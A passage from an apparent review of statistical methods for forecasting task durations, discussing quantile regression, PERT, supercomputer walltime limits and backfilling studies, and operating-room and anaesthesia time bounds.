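This reproduces each task's forecast distribution. For example, 80% of random levels fall below 0.8, so 80% of simulated durations fall below the forecast's 80th percentile. Levels beyond the outermost fitted quantiles require an assumption about the tail.

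Suppose five independent size-5 tasks run in parallel, and a sixth starts when all five have finished. The plan takes 117 minutes on average, and its 95% upper bound is about 147 minutes. A planner who considered only one of the five tasks and the sixth would expect 100 minutes and calculate a 95% bound of 135 minutes, which the plan would exceed about one time in six.

Drawing each task's quantile level separately makes the simulated tasks independent. To include shared delays, the analyst can draw correlated normal variables, one for each task, and convert each into a level between 0 and 1. This method, called a Gaussian copula, keeps each task's distribution and changes only the dependence between tasks. It can still understate the risk of a disaster that delays everything at once, because it makes very extreme delays almost independent unless the correlation is perfect.

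The analyst can use past projects to estimate how strong the dependence is. For each past task, they find the quantile level at which the forecast equals the actual duration. If the levels within a project tend to be all high or all low, the tasks share causes of delay. A simpler approach is to draw one past project at random in each simulation and use its levels together, but this requires records of many projects.

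When the plan always has the same structure, the planner may not need simulation. For example, a team that handles a batch of tasks every day could fit quantile regression to the total time each day's batch took, with the number of tasks and their average size as predictors. These totals already include the effect of shared delays, but the team has far fewer daily totals than individual tasks to learn from.

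In their operating-room study, Dexter and colleagues calculated 90% upper bounds with a formula for single cases and by simulation for two cases in a row. The bounds were long enough for 90% of single cases and 92% of pairs.

### Comparison with project-planning methods

Project planners have estimated uncertain durations since the 1950s with the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). Someone who knows the work gives three figures for each task: a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. PERT then calculates

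mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

standard deviation = (maximum − minimum) / 6

It finds the path with the longest expected duration through the plan and adds the means and variances of the tasks on that path as if the tasks were independent.

PERT's result depends heavily on what people mean by minimum and maximum. Suppose an expert knows the running example perfectly but gives the 5th and 95th percentiles, 25 and 75 minutes, as the extremes for a size-5 task. PERT then calculates a standard deviation of 8.3 minutes instead of the true 15. For ten such tasks in sequence, its 95% bound would be 543 minutes, and 18% of sequences would take longer.

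Trietsch and Baker criticise PERT because its formulas can be accurate only when the standard deviation of task durations is less than about two-thirds of the mean. In the project records they cite, the standard deviation was typically about as large as the mean, and 80% of the cases exceeded the limit. They also criticise PERT for having no step to correct biased estimates, assuming that task durations are independent, and ignoring the extra delay where parallel tasks meet.

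Eight of nine projects run by the same manager would have missed dates that, under PERT's assumptions, they had a 90% chance of meeting. The main reason was optimistic estimates, though the assumption that task durations are independent also contributed. Eight of the nine would have met the dates set by Trietsch and Baker's method, which used the other eight projects to estimate how far each project's actual durations would differ from its estimates.

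Simulation removes the error that arises where parallel tasks meet, but it does not correct biased inputs. Practitioners still disagree about how much of PERT to keep. *Approaches for estimating activity durations and probabilities* (Smith, 2026) re-examines PERT in response to a proposal to replace it with simulation that can represent skewed durations.

Quantile regression replaces the three opinions with records of similar tasks, so it can't help with work that nobody has done before. A planner who has records of both estimates and outcomes can combine the approaches by using the expert's estimate as a predictor. For example, the fitted 95% bound might be 2.1 times the estimate for one kind of task and 1.3 times for another. This corrects consistent optimism and still uses what the expert knows about the particular task.

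Some organisations set targets and reserves as percentiles. Large Norwegian government projects have a cost target at the 50th percentile (P50) and a budget at about the 85th. According to Concept's *State of Norwegian Projects 2025* (2025), 41% of projects cost less than the target and 74% less than the budget. Accurate percentiles would give about 50% and 85%, so the estimates were somewhat optimistic, although the average overrun of the target was only 4.4%.

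*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* examined 69 large Norwegian projects and found the P50 estimates fairly accurate and the intervals reasonably well calibrated, but the intervals' widths did not show which projects were more uncertain. A flat time bound with the right overall coverage has the same weakness. Both Norwegian studies concern costs, and durations may behave differently.

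The US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* sets out ten best practices for scheduling public programmes. According to MPUG, a site for users of project software, one of these is to simulate the whole schedule. The simulation estimates the chance of meeting the completion date and how much reserve time the programme needs for a chosen level of confidence. Quantile regression could supply the task distributions.

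Trietsch and Baker extend the cost rule to whole projects. Starting a task early has a cost, for example because it ties up money and equipment until the project ends. Let α be the sum of these daily costs over all tasks, and β the cost of each day the project is late. The best plan then meets its date with probability β/(α + β), as in the newsvendor formula. If the date is too tight, even starting everything right away may not reach that probability.

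### Does work expand to fill the bound?

A common objection to generous time allowances is that work expands to fill the time available (Parkinson's law). A team that knows its task has a 95% bound of 75 minutes may spend 75 minutes on work that would usually take 50. This concern applies only to people, since a longer time limit does not make a program run more slowly.

Project records often show something like this effect. In Trietsch and Baker's group of nine projects, no task finished earlier than estimated. In a separate construction project, many tasks had recorded durations exactly equal to their estimates. *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* (Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues, 2012) calls this hidden earliness and gives a way to estimate how common it is. Its strength varied between organisations, and in one organisation, one manager out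 of six showed it much more than the others.

These records don't prove that people worked more slowly, because some may have finished early and reported the planned time, or rounded their hours to match it. The effect on the schedule is the same if the next task doesn't start early.

Managers may also overestimate how much a distant deadline lengthens a task. Chicago Booth Review's *This deadline-related mistake may be costing you money* (2014) reports research in which managers overestimated how long workers would take to finish a fixed piece of work when the deadline was far away.

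A planner can limit the damage by keeping the buffer separate from the individual tasks. Suppose the worst case, in which no task in a sequence of ten size-5 tasks finishes before its stated time. If the planner gives each task its 95% bound, the sequence takes about 750 minutes on average. If the planner gives each task its median of 50 minutes, the sequence takes 560 minutes on average, and the 95% bound on the total is about 610. The planner can then promise the customer 610 minutes and still give the team 50-minute targets, as long as everyone understands that half the tasks will miss them.

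Hidden earliness also affects later forecasts. If tasks that would have finished early are recorded as taking exactly their allowance, the 5th percentile and the median move up towards it. Refitted lower bounds would then be too high for deciding when the next person or machine must be ready. Quantiles above the allowance don't change, because the share of tasks that take longer than any time above the allowance stays the same. The upper bound is therefore unaffected by this distortion, but it will gradually rise if people also start to overrun more often because the allowance seems generous. The planner can check for both problems by recording when the work actually ended, separately from the time reserved for it.

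## What have tests on computer jobs found?

Time limits based on quantile regression stop far fewer jobs before they finish than limits based on forecasts of the average. However, adding a buffer based on past errors to a point forecast can also work well. On one large supercomputer log, this method had fewer underestimates and a lower average error than a 95th-percentile model. Only some of the studies tested whether better forecasts shorten the queue.

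### Walltime limits and backfilling

People who submit a job to a shared supercomputer request a number of nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) and a length of time, called the walltime limit. If the job reaches that limit, the scheduler stops it, and the job loses all work since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress.

Users therefore tend to request much more time than they need. Xu and colleagues report that the median job used 36.5% of its requested time on Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, and only 3.5% on the Czech national grid. On the Italian supercomputer Marconi100, which Loreti, Leone and Borghesi (2026) studied in *Duration-Informed Workload Scheduler*, the median time limit was 24 hours and the median job ran for less than a minute.

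Long limits waste capacity because they interfere with backfilling, in which the scheduler starts short jobs in gaps that a larger job cannot use yet. Suppose a machine has ten nodes. Job A occupies six of them and has two hours left before its limit. Job B is first in the queue and needs eight nodes, so the scheduler reserves eight nodes for it starting in two hours. Meanwhile, four nodes are idle.

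Job C needs four nodes and would take one hour. If its user requested three hours, the scheduler must keep it waiting, because C might delay B. If the user requested 90 minutes, C could start immediately. A job that needs only two nodes could start regardless of its time limit, because B will leave two nodes free. This version of the method, called EASY backfilling, is one of the most widely used.

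A computing centre can replace the user's time limit with a runtime forecast, so that the scheduler stops any job that overruns the forecast. It can also keep the user's limit for stopping jobs and use the forecast only to plan the schedule. With the second approach, an underestimate makes reservations less reliable but doesn't cause any job to lose its work.

Another option is to change a job's time limit while it runs. *An Autonomy Loop for Dynamic HPC Job Time Limit Adjustment* (Jakobsche, Simsek and Ciorba, 2025) proposes this for jobs that report their checkpoints. A job that saves its progress every 30 minutes and is stopped at a 100-minute limit would lose its last 10 minutes of work. The scheduler could instead cancel the job after 90 minutes to free the nodes, or extend the limit to just over 120 minutes so the job can save again.

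### SafeWall's buffer

Xu and colleagues' method, SafeWall, sets a walltime limit by adding a buffer to a runtime forecast. Their main test used the log of 540,503 jobs submitted to Theta between 2017 and 2023. They fitted the model on the first 80% and tested it on the rest. Many predictors came from the user's earlier jobs, including the last two runtimes and how close past requests were to the time used. SafeWall kept the requested limit when a user had too little history, and the test excluded those jobs.

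One model used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, to minimise squared error. Another used boosted trees with the pinball loss at τ = 0.95. SafeWall calculates its buffer from a model's errors on the jobs used for fitting:

1. Take all the jobs that ran longer than forecast, and find the 90th percentile of their overruns. This is the shared buffer.
2. Find the same percentile for each user's own overruns.
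3. Average the two figures, giving the user's own figure a weight of n/(n + 10), where n is the number of that user's overruns.

Suppose the shared buffer is 40 seconds and a user with 30 overruns has a figure of 80 seconds. The user's figure gets a weight of 0.75, so SafeWall adds 70 seconds to each of that user's forecasts.

The table gives the main results on the later jobs.

| Method | Jobs underestimated | Mean absolute error (s) | Root mean squared error (s) |
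|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error model | 47.8% | 57 | 961 |
| Squared-error model + SafeWall | 4.3% | 92 | 964 |
| 95th-percentile model | 5.6% | 159 | 686 |
| 95th-percentile model + SafeWall | 3.5% | 148 | 770 |
| Squared-error model + 30 seconds | 7.1% | 78 | 962 |
| Squared-error model + 20% | 1.1% | 547 | 1,809 |

The squared-error model had the lowest average error, but using its predictions as time limits would have stopped nearly half of all jobs. The 95th-percentile model would have stopped close to the intended 5%. Adding SafeWall's buffer to the squared-error model's predictions would have stopped slightly fewer jobs, with a much smaller average error than the 95th-percentile model.

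Xu and colleagues also ran an earlier method that groups similar jobs before forecasting. It underestimated only 3.1% of jobs, but its average error was more than four hours.

SafeWall's underestimation rate was 4.3%, below the 10% target Xu and colleagues set, because of how they define the buffer. They set it at the 90th percentile of the overruns, so it covers 90% of overruns rather than 90% of all jobs. About 48% of jobs overran the original forecast, so about 10% of those, or 4.8% of all jobs, should still overrun even with the buffer. A 10% rate would require a smaller buffer, at roughly the 79th percentile of the overruns, which is the 90th percentile of all errors.

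The same arithmetic fits the study's other logs fairly well. On four systems in the US, Germany and the Czech Republic, the squared-error model underestimated 48% to 49% of jobs, and SafeWall reduced that share to between 4.9% and 6.8%.

The German system had the highest of these rates, with 6.6% of durations censored, mostly because jobs had reached their limits. SafeWall treats such a job as if it had finished at its limit, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge can make the buffer too small.

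With a buffer meant to cover 90% of its overruns, the 95th-percentile model should have underestimated only about 0.6% of jobs, but it underestimated 3.5%. Overruns were probably larger on the later jobs than on the jobs used for fitting. Conformal calibration avoids part of this problem because it measures errors on jobs held out from fitting.

### Is a buffer better than a quantile model?

The Theta results suggest that direct quantile regression may not give the best limits. Even adding 30 seconds to every forecast worked reasonably well. A buffer is also easier to maintain, because changing the risk level requires only a new percentile of past errors, whereas Xu and colleagues would have to train another quantile model.

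But this result depends on an unusually accurate point forecast. Xu and colleagues measure accuracy by dividing the smaller of the forecast and the actual runtime by the larger, and their average on Theta was 97%. By the same measure, XGBoost forecasts averaged only 51% to 67% on the three supercomputer logs used in *TARE* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). When most forecasts are wrong by only a few seconds, a buffer of about a minute covers most errors and leaves little for a quantile model to improve.

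Some of the accuracy on Theta may come from information that a real scheduler would not have. Xu and colleagues calculate a user's history from jobs submitted before the new one. They describe these jobs as completed, but a job submitted earlier may still be running when the next one arrives. If the history included that job's final runtime, the forecasts would look more accurate than they could be in practice, especially for users who submit many similar jobs at once.

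Mean absolute error is also a poor way to compare upper bounds, since the median minimises it. The pinball loss at τ = 0.95 would be a fairer measure, but the study does not report it.

The quantile model had a lower root mean squared error than the buffered forecast, at 686 seconds against 964. This measure depends heavily on a few very large errors. If one job in a thousand were wrong by 8.4 hours and all other forecasts were perfect, the root mean squared error would be about 960 seconds. A buffer of a minute or two hardly affects such errors. The quantile model roughly halved the average squared error, so it must have avoided some of the largest errors, though the figures don't show whether these were overruns.

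SafeWall also adds the same number of seconds to all of a user's jobs, whether the forecast is two minutes or ten hours. As with a standard OLS interval, the buffer could be too long for short jobs and too short for long ones even if the overall underestimation rate looks right. Rates by forecast length would show whether this happened on Theta, but Xu and colleagues report only overall rates.

There is also little evidence for setting buffers by user. Among users with at least ten jobs in the test period, average errors in the earlier and later periods had a correlation of only 0.17. The comparison also doesn't include the shared buffer on its own, so it is unclear how much the personal part adds.

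### A test where quantile regression did better

Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Interference-Aware Edge Runtime Prediction with Conformal Matrix Completion*, found a clear advantage for quantile regression. They studied edge computing, in which programs run on small devices near the people or machines that use them instead of in a distant data centre. Their data contain 410,970 observations of 249 test programs on 24 devices, from a microcontroller to desktop computers.

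In most of these observations, two to four programs ran on the same device at once. Competition for memory and processors sometimes made a program 20 times slower.

Huang and colleagues compared upper bounds on runtime from quantile regression with those from a squared-error model. They applied conformal calibration to both, so runtimes should exceed the two sets of bounds equally often. They then measured how far the bounds lay above the actual runtimes, as a percentage of each runtime. The quantile bounds were significantly tighter, especially when only a small share of runtimes was allowed to exceed them.

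The likely reason is that the spread of runtimes was predictable. Runtimes were fairly steady for programs that ran alone but varied much more for those that shared a device, and the model's inputs included which other programs were running. The quantile model could adjust its margin accordingly, while the squared-error model had one margin for each calibration group. Huang and colleagues reduced the squared-error model's disadvantage by calibrating separately for each number of simultaneous programs, but programs and devices can still differ within a group.

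They also found that for a 95% bound on programs that ran alone, fitting at a quantile level between 80% and 90%, rather than at 95%, and then calibrating gave the tightest results. Lower quantiles are easier to estimate, and calibration can supply the remaining margin.

Their network learned eight quantile levels together, which increased the typical training time from 11.5 to 12.1 seconds. Quantile regression therefore doesn't require a separate model for every level, although some software has this drawback.

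The study used repeated runs of standard test programs under controlled conditions, with fixed or equivalent inputs for each program. But on a supercomputer, the same program may take minutes with one input and days with another. The study also did not test whether the tighter bounds led to better schedules.

### Very high quantiles and changing workloads

A computing centre might choose the 99th percentile instead of the 95th if overruns are very harmful. Jiheon Choi and Sangyoon Oh did this in UARP, a 2026 method for setting limits. According to Ajou University's page of Choi's publications, UARP fits several quantiles, starts from the 99th percentile and adds a margin based on errors in the median forecast. The margin is larger for jobs whose runtimes are harder to predict.

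On four supercomputers, 92% to 99% of jobs finished within UARP's limits. Users' own limits let 78% to 99% finish, while existing machine-learning forecasts would have stopped 33% to 64% of jobs. Machine use stayed within 1% to 2% of its level under ordinary EASY backfilling, so UARP's main benefit was that it stopped fewer jobs than the other forecasts.

A correct 99th-percentile bound would let 99% of jobs finish even without the extra margin, so 92% on the worst system is a large shortfall. Such high bounds depend on few past jobs and can soon become wrong if users change what they run.

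Choi and Oh's next method, DARP, addresses such changes by combining quantile regression with a buffer that grows or shrinks according to how often recent jobs overran their forecasts. Across five logs, it reduced the share of stopped jobs from 58% to under 2%. It retrained the model 0.4 times on average, while the comparison methods retrained between 125 and 1,147 times. DARP reacts to the overruns themselves, so it does not need to identify why jobs have become slower.

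### Cautious limits on Fugaku and Eagle

*Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to shorten users' time limits with point forecasts, not quantile regression. The results show how much protection a limit needs when forecasts are less accurate than on Theta.

Researchers used about 24 million jobs from the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and 11 million from Eagle in the US. For each day, they trained neural networks on the previous 30 days of jobs and forecast how long that day's jobs would take. The forecasts were wrong by 88 minutes on average on Fugaku and 99 minutes on Eagle. For jobs whose descriptions had appeared in the training data, the average error was 49 minutes on Fugaku and 42 minutes on Eagle.

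The table shows how many jobs each policy would have stopped early. The time saved is the reduction in unused requested time, and a job stopped early counts as saving nothing.

| Policy | Fugaku: jobs stopped | Fugaku: time saved | Eagle: jobs stopped | Eagle: time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast as the limit | 41.1% | 56% | 31.7% | 62% |
| 1.5 × forecast | 20.1% | 64% | 20.9% | 68% |
| 0.9 × user's limit | 3.0% | 14% | 1.2% | 12% |
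| Bounded adjustment | 1.1% | 19% | 1.0% | 32% |
| Bounded adjustment, stricter for new jobs | 0.9% | 20% | 0.6% | 26% |

OLS forecasts did worse than the neural networks and would have stopped 43% to 44% of jobs if used directly as limits.

Increasing every runtime forecast by half still left about a fifth of jobs without enough time. A single multiplier high enough for 99% of jobs would have to be larger, and it would set needlessly long time limits for predictable jobs. Quantile regression might help by using a smaller margin for familiar jobs than for new ones.

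The bounded adjustment halves the user's limit if the forecast is less than 10% of that limit, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A user who requests ten hours for a job with a forecast of 40 minutes gets five hours. The rule stops a job early only if it runs for more than five times its forecast.

The stricter version first multiplies the forecasts for unfamiliar jobs by 1.5, so it halves the limits of fewer of those jobs. Even so, a rate of 0.9% would mean tens of thousands of stopped jobs a year on a machine that ran 24 million jobs in about three years.

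Romero-Ugalde and colleagues included only jobs that had finished successfully, which excludes those that reached the user's original time limit. They also did not simulate the queue, so the saving is in requested time, and waiting times may not fall by the same proportion.

### Do forecasts fail for the largest jobs?

Xiao and colleagues found that the largest 10% of jobs accounted for 81% to 87% of all node-hours (nodes multiplied by hours of use) in the logs from Eagle and two Argonne machines, Mira and Intrepid. They compared XGBoost forecasts with the time limits users had requested, both for all jobs and for this top tenth.

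| System | XGBoost: all jobs underestimated | XGBoost: top tenth underestimated | User's limit: all jobs underestimated | User's limit: top tenth underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 39.9% | 72.7% | 11.0% | 34.1% |
| Mira | 54.0% | 77.9% | 17.1% | 32.2% |
| Intrepid | 48.7% | 75.7% | 11.5% | 26.0% |

These figures may overstate how much worse forecasts are for large jobs, because Xiao and colleagues ranked the jobs by the node-hours each job actually used, which depend on how long it ran. A job that runs unexpectedly long is therefore more likely both to enter the top tenth and to exceed its forecast.

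Even perfect forecasts would show this pattern, as with the electricity forecasts grouped by actual demand. In the running example, every task in the slowest tenth takes longer than its correct median forecast, and about 21% of them take longer than their correct 95% upper bound.

The effect is weaker in real logs because the number of nodes also affects which jobs rank highest. It still makes the top-tenth rates a poor estimate of the risk for a job already known to be large when the user submits it.

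The user's limit was too low less often than XGBoost's forecast in every group, as expected when comparing an upper limit with a point forecast. The scheduler stops jobs at the user's limit, so many of the jobs that ran past it probably just took a little longer to shut down. If so, their full durations are unknown, and the limit may have been much further from the time they needed than the logged durations indicate.

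Xiao and colleagues avoided the ranking problem in their second test. They multiplied each job's requested nodes by its requested time, then used the user's limit for the top tenth of jobs and the XGBoost forecast for the rest. This rule identified 80% to 91% of the jobs that turned out to be the largest.

They then replayed four queues from Mira and Intrepid with EASY backfilling, using the forecasts only for planning and not to stop jobs. Compared with using XGBoost for every job, the mixed rule shortened average waits by 8.4% and 7.8% in the two queues for short jobs, and by 2.8% and 0.3% in the two for long jobs. The number of backfilled jobs rose by 50% to 115%, although the starting number was small in some years. These results support using more cautious estimates for large jobs, which upper quantiles could also provide.

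### Do better forecasts shorten the queue?

A more accurate forecast does not always change the schedule. In the ten-node example, job C can start immediately if its forecast is two hours or less. Correcting that forecast from 110 minutes to 60 would greatly reduce the error but would not make any job start sooner.

Poor forecasts can also produce large improvements. In *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, Shafin and Ahmed (2026) used records from AuverGrid, a French computing grid. When they split the records at random, their best model explained 70% of the variance in runtimes. When they trained on earlier jobs and tested on later ones, the best model explained only 24% and tended to underestimate long jobs.

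They nevertheless used the second model to run the jobs with the shortest forecasts first. In a simulation of 69,523 jobs on a single server, this cut the average wait by 51% compared with running jobs in order of arrival. Shortest-first scheduling only requires forecasts that rank jobs roughly correctly, and a model can often distinguish a five-minute job from a ten-hour one. The gain came from combining forecasts with a different scheduling rule, and a real system with many nodes and backfilling might gain much less.

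Loreti and colleagues also prioritized jobs with short forecasts, but combined this with backfilling on a simulated Marconi100. With a random split of the data, their point forecasts underestimated about 20% of jobs, compared with 1.4% for users' limits. Average waiting time still fell by 11% compared with ordinary EASY backfilling. The simulation covered only one day and 4,407 jobs, and it doesn't separate the benefit of better forecasts from that of running short jobs first.

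*CENTILE* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests quantiles more directly. Its neural network predicts a whole distribution of runtimes from the job's request and the user's recent jobs. The scheduler uses one quantile of this distribution for EASY backfilling but still stops the job at the user's limit. The quantile can therefore be less cautious than it would need to be as a hard limit.

In replays of several months of supercomputer jobs, this reduced the average bounded slowdown by up to about 77% compared with relying on users' estimates. Slowdown is a job's total time, including the wait, divided by its running time. A ten-minute job that waits 50 minutes has a slowdown of 6, while a 1,000-minute job with the same wait has a slowdown of 1.05. The bounded version sets a minimum running time so that very short jobs do not dominate the average.

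Improvements for short jobs therefore affect average slowdown much more than the average wait. In Loreti and colleagues' simulation, average slowdown fell by 95%, but the average wait fell by only 11%. The 77% reduction does not mean that the queue was 77% shorter.

Quantile forecasts have also helped schedule data processing at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. In *Uncertainty estimation through quantile forest for prescriptive scheduling of data processing*, Carrasco, Aburto and colleagues (2024) used boosted trees to predict how long each processing task would take and a quantile forest to estimate the uncertainty. Their forecasting tool reduced total flow time, which includes waiting and processing, by 5.7%. Scheduling methods that took the uncertainty into account reduced flow time further.

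## What have tests on work done by people found?

Bounds on how long people's work will take can be as reliable as intended when there are enough records of similar work. At one large hospital, about 95% of the next year's operations lasted at least as long as their 5% lower bounds. Those bounds came from a lognormal distribution for each procedure, not from quantile regression. A quantile regression study of anaesthesia showed how predictors affect fast and slow cases differently, but it did not test its forecasts on new patients. In software development, intervals based on past projects often covered fewer later projects than intended.

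### Anaesthetic induction in Taipei

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *A Quantile Regression Approach to Estimating the Distribution of Anesthetic Procedure Time*, studied how long it took to anaesthetise each of 1,060 patients at a hospital in Taipei. They measured the time from when the anaesthetist, the room and the patient were ready until staff could begin positioning the patient for surgery.

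The first row of the table gives the fitted quantiles for a fairly healthy orthopaedic patient with a fully qualified anaesthetist and no extra procedures. The other rows show how many minutes each factor adds or subtracts.

| Factor | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case (min) | 5 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| First- or second-year resident | 0 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +6 |
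| Severe illness | 0 | 0 | +1 | +3 | +7 |
| Catheter in an artery | +3 | +4 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Catheter in a central vein | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 | +9 |
| Epidural catheter | +5 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 |
| Bronchoscopy (a camera in the airway) | +5 | +5 | +4 | +9 | +16 |
| Surgeon already in the room | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −6 |

An arterial catheter adds about six minutes to both the median and the 90th percentile of anaesthetic induction time, so it makes inductions longer without making the slow ones much less predictable. Bronchoscopy adds four minutes to the median but 16 to the 90th percentile. Junior residents are as quick as qualified anaesthetists at the 25th percentile and six minutes slower at the 90th.

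Adding up a column gives a bound for any combination of factors. The 80% interval for the simple case is 5 to 20 minutes. When a junior resident treats a severely ill patient who needs bronchoscopy and both arterial and central venous catheters, the interval is 18 to 64 minutes, about three times as wide.

Some of these effects are uncertain. Only 83 patients had a bronchoscopy, and the 95% confidence interval for its effect on the 90th percentile runs from about 4 to 28 minutes.

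Wu and colleagues conclude that junior residents need more time in complicated cases, but the table doesn't show this. The 90th percentile describes slow cases among patients with the same recorded predictors, and those cases can be slow for reasons other than complexity. Testing the claim would require a term for the combined effect of inexperience and difficult procedures.

### Choosing predictors by their effect on the mean

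Wu and colleagues used least squares to choose the predictors for their quantile regressions. They regressed the logarithm of induction time on all the candidate predictors, then added or removed predictors according to their statistical significance.

Screening predictors by their effect on the mean can discard one that affects only the spread. Suppose two kinds of task both average 50 minutes, with standard deviations of 5 and 15 minutes. Their 95th percentiles are 58 and 75 minutes, but a regression for the mean would find no difference. The screen in Taipei dropped regional anaesthesia, which numbs only part of the body, because it had no significant effect on the mean (p = 0.31). It may still have made induction times more or less variable, but the quantile regressions could not show this because they left it out.

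The screen was also unnecessary. The candidate predictors amount to about 15 coefficients, with about 70 patients for each coefficient. Keeping them all would lower the coverage of a 90th-percentile bound on new cases by only about 0.6 percentage points, according to the approximate formula given earlier. With fewer records, an analyst could select predictors separately for each quantile by adding a lasso penalty to the pinball loss.

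The two steps also produced forecasts that are hard to reconcile. For a severely ill patient with all three catheters and a junior resident, the least-squares model gives a mean of 44 minutes. The quantile model gives a median of 32 minutes and a 75th percentile of 42 minutes, so the mean would be higher than three-quarters of the durations.

Wu and colleagues attribute such gaps to skewed durations, but the models' formulas probably explain why the gap is larger with catheters. The ratio of mean to median is about 1.2 for the same patient without catheters and 1.4 with all three. The least-squares model uses logarithms, so each catheter multiplies the duration, and three together almost triple it. In the quantile model, the three catheters add 18 minutes to the median.

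Wu and colleagues evaluated both models only on the patients used to fit them. On those patients, the predictors reduced the pinball loss by 19% to 26%, depending on the quantile. A test on new patients would show which model fits better.

Wu and colleagues suggest investigating any induction that exceeds its predicted 75th or 90th percentile. Such investigations could reveal a need for training. But a tenth of inductions would exceed even a perfectly accurate 90th percentile, so one long case is weak evidence that something went wrong.

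### Lower bounds tested on the next year's operations

Titler and colleagues tested bounds on new cases. They wanted to know which operations would last long enough for an anaesthesia resident or nurse to take a 30-minute break to pump breast milk. The break could start 15 minutes after surgery began and had to end before surgery did, so the operation had to last at least 45 minutes.

The lower bound for each procedure was calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of past surgical times. The number of standard deviations below the mean comes from Student's t distribution, so it is larger when there are few past cases, at about 1.66 with 99 cases and 2.92 with three.

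For the robot-assisted prostate operation described earlier, the 5% lower bound is 175 minutes with 99 past cases. With only three past cases and the same mean and standard deviation, Titler and colleagues give a bound of 124 minutes. (The standard formula also allows for error in the estimated mean, which would lower this to about 110.)

Researchers calculated lower bounds on the duration of operations from three years of records, covering 95,146 operations, and compared them with the durations of the 30,987 operations performed the following year. Of these, 4.86% were shorter than their bound (99% confidence interval 4.55% to 5.19%). The rate was between 4.6% and 5.2% at each of the three sites.

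This is strong evidence because the test was large and used later cases. It doesn't show whether the bounds were equally accurate for every procedure, since errors in opposite directions could cancel within a site. It also covers only lower bounds, but the earlier scheduling study by Dexter and colleagues found that 90% upper bounds were similarly accurate for single cases.

The bounds were cautious. They identified 39% of operations as reliably long enough for a break, although 72% lasted at least 45 minutes. More predictors might have narrowed the bounds and identified more of these operations, but Titler and colleagues did not test this.

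The lognormal distribution may fit some stages of an operation less well. *Preventing Prolonged Times to Awakening While Mitigating the Risk of Patient Awareness* looked at the time from the start of surgical closure to the end of surgery for 244 procedures with at least 29 cases each. The 5% lower limits from the lognormal model averaged 6.0 minutes, while the 5th percentiles taken directly from the records averaged 5.2 minutes, so the model's limits seem slightly too high for this stage.

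### When is a distribution for each procedure enough?

Fitting a separate lognormal distribution for each type of task is enough when the type explains most of the predictable variation and each type has at least a few past cases. This method needs only two past cases per type, while a 5% lower bound that assumes no particular distribution needs 19. Its bounds also widen automatically when there are few past cases, unlike those from ordinary quantile regression.

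Whether a hospital has enough cases depends on how finely it divides them. *Percentages of Surgical Procedure Combinations That Were Performed Just Once or Twice* (Dexter, Fahy and Epstein, 2026) reports that at Florida hospitals in 2024, about 84% of the combinations of procedures performed in a quarter occurred only once or twice, and these made up about 44% of operations.

Titler and colleagues had enough past cases for all but 2% of operations, partly because they used three years of records. They also matched operations by main procedure alone, which gives larger samples but groups operations that included additional procedures with those that didn't.

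Regression becomes more useful as the number of relevant predictors grows. The factors in Wu and colleagues' final model have 1,344 possible combinations, more than the number of patients, so estimating a separate distribution for each would be impossible. Regression estimates the effect of a catheter from all patients who had one and applies it to combinations that rarely or never occurred. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the formula describes the way the effects combine.

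Dean, Meisami and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile regression forests for individualized surgery scheduling*, argue that conventional distributions ignore most of what hospitals know about each patient. They used quantile forests to forecast a distribution of possible durations for each operation at a New York cancer centre, and chose start times that balanced patients' waiting against overtime. They report that the individual distributions considerably improved the schedules. This supports using more predictors, but the study did not measure how often actual durations fell within predicted bounds.

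For rare procedures, Dexter and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which can start from the surgeon's or scheduler's estimate and give past cases more weight as they accumulate. They also warn that lower average errors do not necessarily let a hospital perform more operations, and cite a systematic review of machine-learning forecasts in which none of the studies had measured productivity.

### Recent forecasts of surgery duration

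Some recent studies test forecasts on later operations but report only the errors of point forecasts. In *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration*, Kabata, Ito and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 45,647 operations at two Japanese hospitals from 2021 to 2023. They tested it on 17,559 operations from 2024 and describe it as well calibrated.

In their study, calibration means that forecasts agree with actual durations on average. They regressed the logarithm of actual duration on the logarithm of the forecast and found an intercept of 0.423 and a slope of 0.921, where perfect forecasts would give 0 and 1. According to this line, operations forecast to take 60 minutes typically took about 66, and those forecast to take 300 took about 292. The intercept and slope don't show how far individual operations fell from the line, which determines how wide a prediction interval should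 be.

*Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* (2026) tested a model on 8,728 later operations. The model's mean absolute error was 40 minutes, compared with 52 for the forecasts built into the hospital's records system. A randomised pilot study, *Accuracy of operative time prediction in endometriosis surgery* (2026), uses the share of estimates within ten minutes of the actual time as its main measure. This measure is easy to understand, but it applies the same margin to every operation, however much its length varies.

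Cheng, Liu and colleagues applied conformal prediction to surgery times in *Personalized Uncertainty Quantification in Operating Room (PUQOR)*. Their conference abstract reports better estimates than the records system Epic's and nearly the same accuracy as surgeons' own, but gives no coverage figures. A test on later operations would be especially useful, because these may differ from the operations used for calibration.

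### Software effort and issue resolution

Bayley and Falessi (2018), in *Optimizing Prediction Intervals by Tuning Random Forest via Meta-Validation*, tested prediction intervals for the effort needed to build web applications. They fitted random forests to the earliest two-thirds of 195 records, each with 15 predictors, and tested them on the rest. They tried 20 settings for the number of predictors that each tree considers at a split.

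With the software's default setting, intervals meant to contain 90%, 95% and 99% of outcomes contained fewer than that. Only 35%, 30% and 30% of the settings, respectively, reached these targets. The choice of setting also significantly affected the intervals' width.

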